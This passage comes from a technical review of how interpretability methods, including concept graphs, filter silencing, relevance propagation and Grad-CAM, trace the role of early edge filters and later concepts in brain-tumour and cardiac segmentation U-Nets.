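Skip connections make this test harder to interpret, because a decoder layer receives copied encoder maps as well as the maps from the layer below. Silencing every group in the layer below except group i leaves the copied maps intact, so group j may respond to the tumour even if group i contributes nothing useful. A simple control is to silence group i as well. If the score stays the same, the information must have come by another route.

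The trails also pass only through the layers the researcher selects, in order. If an edge group in layer 3 acts mainly through the top skip connection, its influence goes from the first level straight to the last decoder layers. The trail would still show it passing through white matter and the tumour boundary, because the graph has no direct link for the skip connection. Kori and colleagues say the graph is meant to be representative, not complete.

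Even a correct link shows only that one group's response carries over into another. The layers after that may ignore it.

### Links measured with small changes

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* avoids the abnormal state by making only small changes. It represents a concept in an earlier layer as a direction in that layer's activations, pointing from random images towards examples of the concept. For each example of a concept in a later layer, it calculates whether a small step in this direction would bring the later layer's response closer to the later concept's average. The link's weight is the share of examples where the step would do this, so 40 out of 50 examples gives a weight of 0.8.

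On the corner image, this approach would find the links that silencing misses. The corner unit is active there, so a small increase in V or H raises its output. The weight measures how often such an increase raises the output, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent effect can still get a weight of 1.

The study tested its method on classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. On average over 50 classes, suppressing a discovered concept at each layer lowered accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction. Concepts with stronger paths to a class also tended to be associated with higher scores for that class. Both tests connect the graph to the network's output, which the 2020 study did not do.

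Its graphs show how low-level concepts can combine. In one network, oriented patterns and the colour brown in the first layer fed into a green-and-brown oriented pattern in the second. Several layers later, wheels and patches of asphalt fed into "wheel on the road". Early layers had more concepts with weaker links, and the last layer usually had about two, one for the object and one for its background. The study attributes the weak early links to many classes sharing the same colours and textures. If tumour networks work the same way, an edge group would probably have weak links to many anatomical groups, and a single strong trail from "concave edges" to "enhancing tumour" would be unusual.

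### Removing or replacing early filters

The most direct way to test whether a tumour outline depends on early edge filters is to silence them in a trained network and measure the drop in Dice score. Published results of this kind for the first layers of a medical U-Net are hard to find, if any exist. BioExp can run the test, but the 2020 study reports no scores from it. An informative version would silence the edge filters separately in the maps that go down to the next level and in the copy that crosses the skip connection. Comparing the two drops in Dice score would show which route matters more.

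*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) reports that silencing an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change an ImageNet classifier's prediction for a photograph. But those were the filters that contributed most to the prediction for that image, and a classifier gives the whole image one label. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so similar silencing might shift a tumour's border while the network still detects the tumour.

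*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) offers the nearest equivalent for segmentation. It traces each prediction backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer according to how much each contributed. In the simplest form of the rule, an input that supplied z(i) out of a total z receives z(i)/z of the relevance. For pixel 4 in the six-pixel example, the deep score supplied 0.5 and the edge 0.3, so the deep route receives 62.5% of the relevance and the edge filter 37.5%.

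Dreyer and colleagues treated every filter as a separate concept and tested the method on a U-Net that segments street scenes. They set feature maps to zero in order of relevance and measured how much the average score within the predicted region changed. Choosing filters by relevance changed the score much more than choosing those with the strongest responses (4.90 against 3.03 on their scale, averaged over several layers). A strong response is therefore a poor guide to whether the network uses a filter, and concept masks and activation maps show only how filters respond.

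This measure also understates the importance of edges. In the six-pixel example, the edge response changed only the two outermost layers of pixels inside the tumour. In a round tumour with a radius of 20 pixels, those layers contain only about 19% of the pixels. Even if edge filters covered every direction, they would receive only about 6% of the tumour's total relevance. The average score would barely fall without them, although they determine where the border goes. Border distance would be a better measure for early filters, as it would be for sparse boundary features. The relevance scores were also noisiest in the lower network layers for two of the rules compared.

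Relevance could still help interpret the trails. Dreyer and colleagues calculate what share of a concept's relevance lies outside the object. For the U-Net, this share correlated at 0.55 with how strongly the concept's relevance changed when they altered the background. The same calculation on a tumour network could test whether the "lateral brain boundary" in the trails contributes to the tumour outline or is only active at the same time.

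In *Critical Assessment of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, Karimi, Warfield and Gholipour (2020) gave the whole encoder of a 3D network similar to a U-Net random weights, froze it, and trained only the decoder. This goes far beyond freezing a random first layer, since the encoder contains 33 of the network's 51 convolutional layers.

| Target | Dice, trained encoder | Dice, random frozen encoder |
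|---|---|---|
| Liver on CT | 0.967 | 0.940 |
| Cortical plate (the developing cortex) on fetal MRI | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| Brain lesions of tuberous sclerosis on MRI | 0.678 | 0.670 |

Karimi and colleagues call the drop small, which is fair for the two brain tasks, but for the liver the shortfall from a perfect score nearly doubled, from 0.033 to 0.060. They also found that filters in fully trained networks had typically changed by less than a quarter of their original size and still looked random, although the feature maps showed recognisable structure. Their explanation is that a random filter responds most strongly to a striped pattern much like the one that most strongly activates a regular striped filter, so a varied set of random filters already detects edges.

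As with a frozen random first layer, these scores show only that training does not have to create special edge detectors. The outlines may still depend on edges. The scores also point to a problem with grouping filters by their weights, because that method might find no edge group in a random encoder whose feature maps are full of edges.

Another solution is to build the concepts into the prediction. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classification, including skin lesions, by making every prediction pass through a graph of discovered concepts. One of the concepts in its melanoma example resembles a lesion boundary. The design ensures that the classifier uses the graph, but it doesn't produce outlines and can't explain an already trained U-Net.

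### Large regions before small ones

The layer-by-layer Grad-CAM maps of Natekar and colleagues seem to show a different order from "edges first". In all three of their brain-tumour networks, the maps of the earliest layers highlighted the background. In the two networks with skip connections, the highlighting moved to the brain and the whole tumour within the first few layers, and finer outlines appeared only near the end. Necrosis and enhancing tumour often separated only in the last few layers. In SimUnet, the tumour stood out only in the final layers, and the middle layers seemed to contain almost no spatial information.

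Natekar and colleagues call this a top-down approach and compare it with human vision, in which large features tend to take precedence over small ones. The sequence was clearest in the network with the highest Dice scores. But they judged the maps by eye, and three networks are too few to link the sequence to performance.

"Edges first" and "large regions first" can both be true because "edges first" describes the pattern that makes a single unit respond, while "large regions first" describes the total area that a layer's heatmap highlights. The pattern has to be small in an early layer, but if first-level units respond to short edges and brightness all over the brain, the heatmap, which is a weighted sum of their responses, covers the brain. Each deeper unit covers more of the image but responds in fewer places. From the first level to the fourth, a unit's receptive field grows from 5 to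 68 pixels across, while the highlighted area might shrink from 14,400 pixels of brain to 1,260 pixels of tumour.

The tumour's appearance in early-layer heatmaps needs a similar explanation. The whole tumour is bright on T2-FLAIR, so an early feature map that follows FLAIR brightness already marks it, and Grad-CAM would give such a map a high weight. The heatmap then shows where the evidence is, but the network may identify that evidence as tumour only in much later layers.

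Natekar and colleagues propose that skip and residual connections help the encoder learn spatial information earlier. SimUnet's early maps may instead contain much the same information as those of networks with these connections, but their effect on the output has to pass through the whole network, where positive and negative effects can cancel before Grad-CAM averages them. Training one network without skip connections and another without residual connections would show which omission delays the tumour's appearance. Plotting SimUnet's early feature maps directly would show whether anything is missing from them.

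The late separation of necrosis and enhancing tumour fits the idea that local detail enters near the end of the network. The two differ in brightness on T1Gd, so a first-level filter can distinguish them once deeper layers have identified the area as tumour. The top skip connection would carry that contrast to the late layers, where the separation happens. But SimUnet, which lacks this connection, also separates the two regions late, so the connection is evidently not necessary.

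### Concepts in a heart network

Anatomical concepts in the middle of a network need not match the categories that doctors care about. Janik, Dodd and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI*, studied a U-Net that outlines the two ventricles and the heart muscle. The images came from 100 patients who were either healthy or had one of four heart conditions. The researchers cut each image into at most five patches of roughly even brightness, enlarged the patches to full image size, and recorded the middle layer's responses to them. They sorted these responses into 65 clusters and treated each as a possible concept.

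To score a concept for a condition, Janik and colleagues calculated the share of that condition's images in which the middle layer's gradient pointed towards the concept. The scores hardly depended on the condition. Within a cluster, the highest and lowest scores differed by 3.4% on average. The largest difference, about 25%, came from a cluster that partly represented the right ventricle and scored 0.49 for patients with a previous heart attack. They conclude that the concepts represent the heart's anatomy more than its diseases. This makes sense, because the network was trained on outlines alone, without diagnoses.

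The study examined only the middle layer, so it cannot show which edges feed into a concept such as "right ventricle". Its method of preparing patches would not suit edges either. When a patch 35 pixels wide is enlarged to 348, a border that was sharp over one pixel spreads over about ten. The brightness change across a 3×3 edge filter is then roughly a tenth of the original step, and the filter's response falls by the same factor. Some clusters may also reflect features that a more accurate network would not have, since the better of the study's two network versions had an average Dice score of only 0.66 on the 30 patients not used for training.
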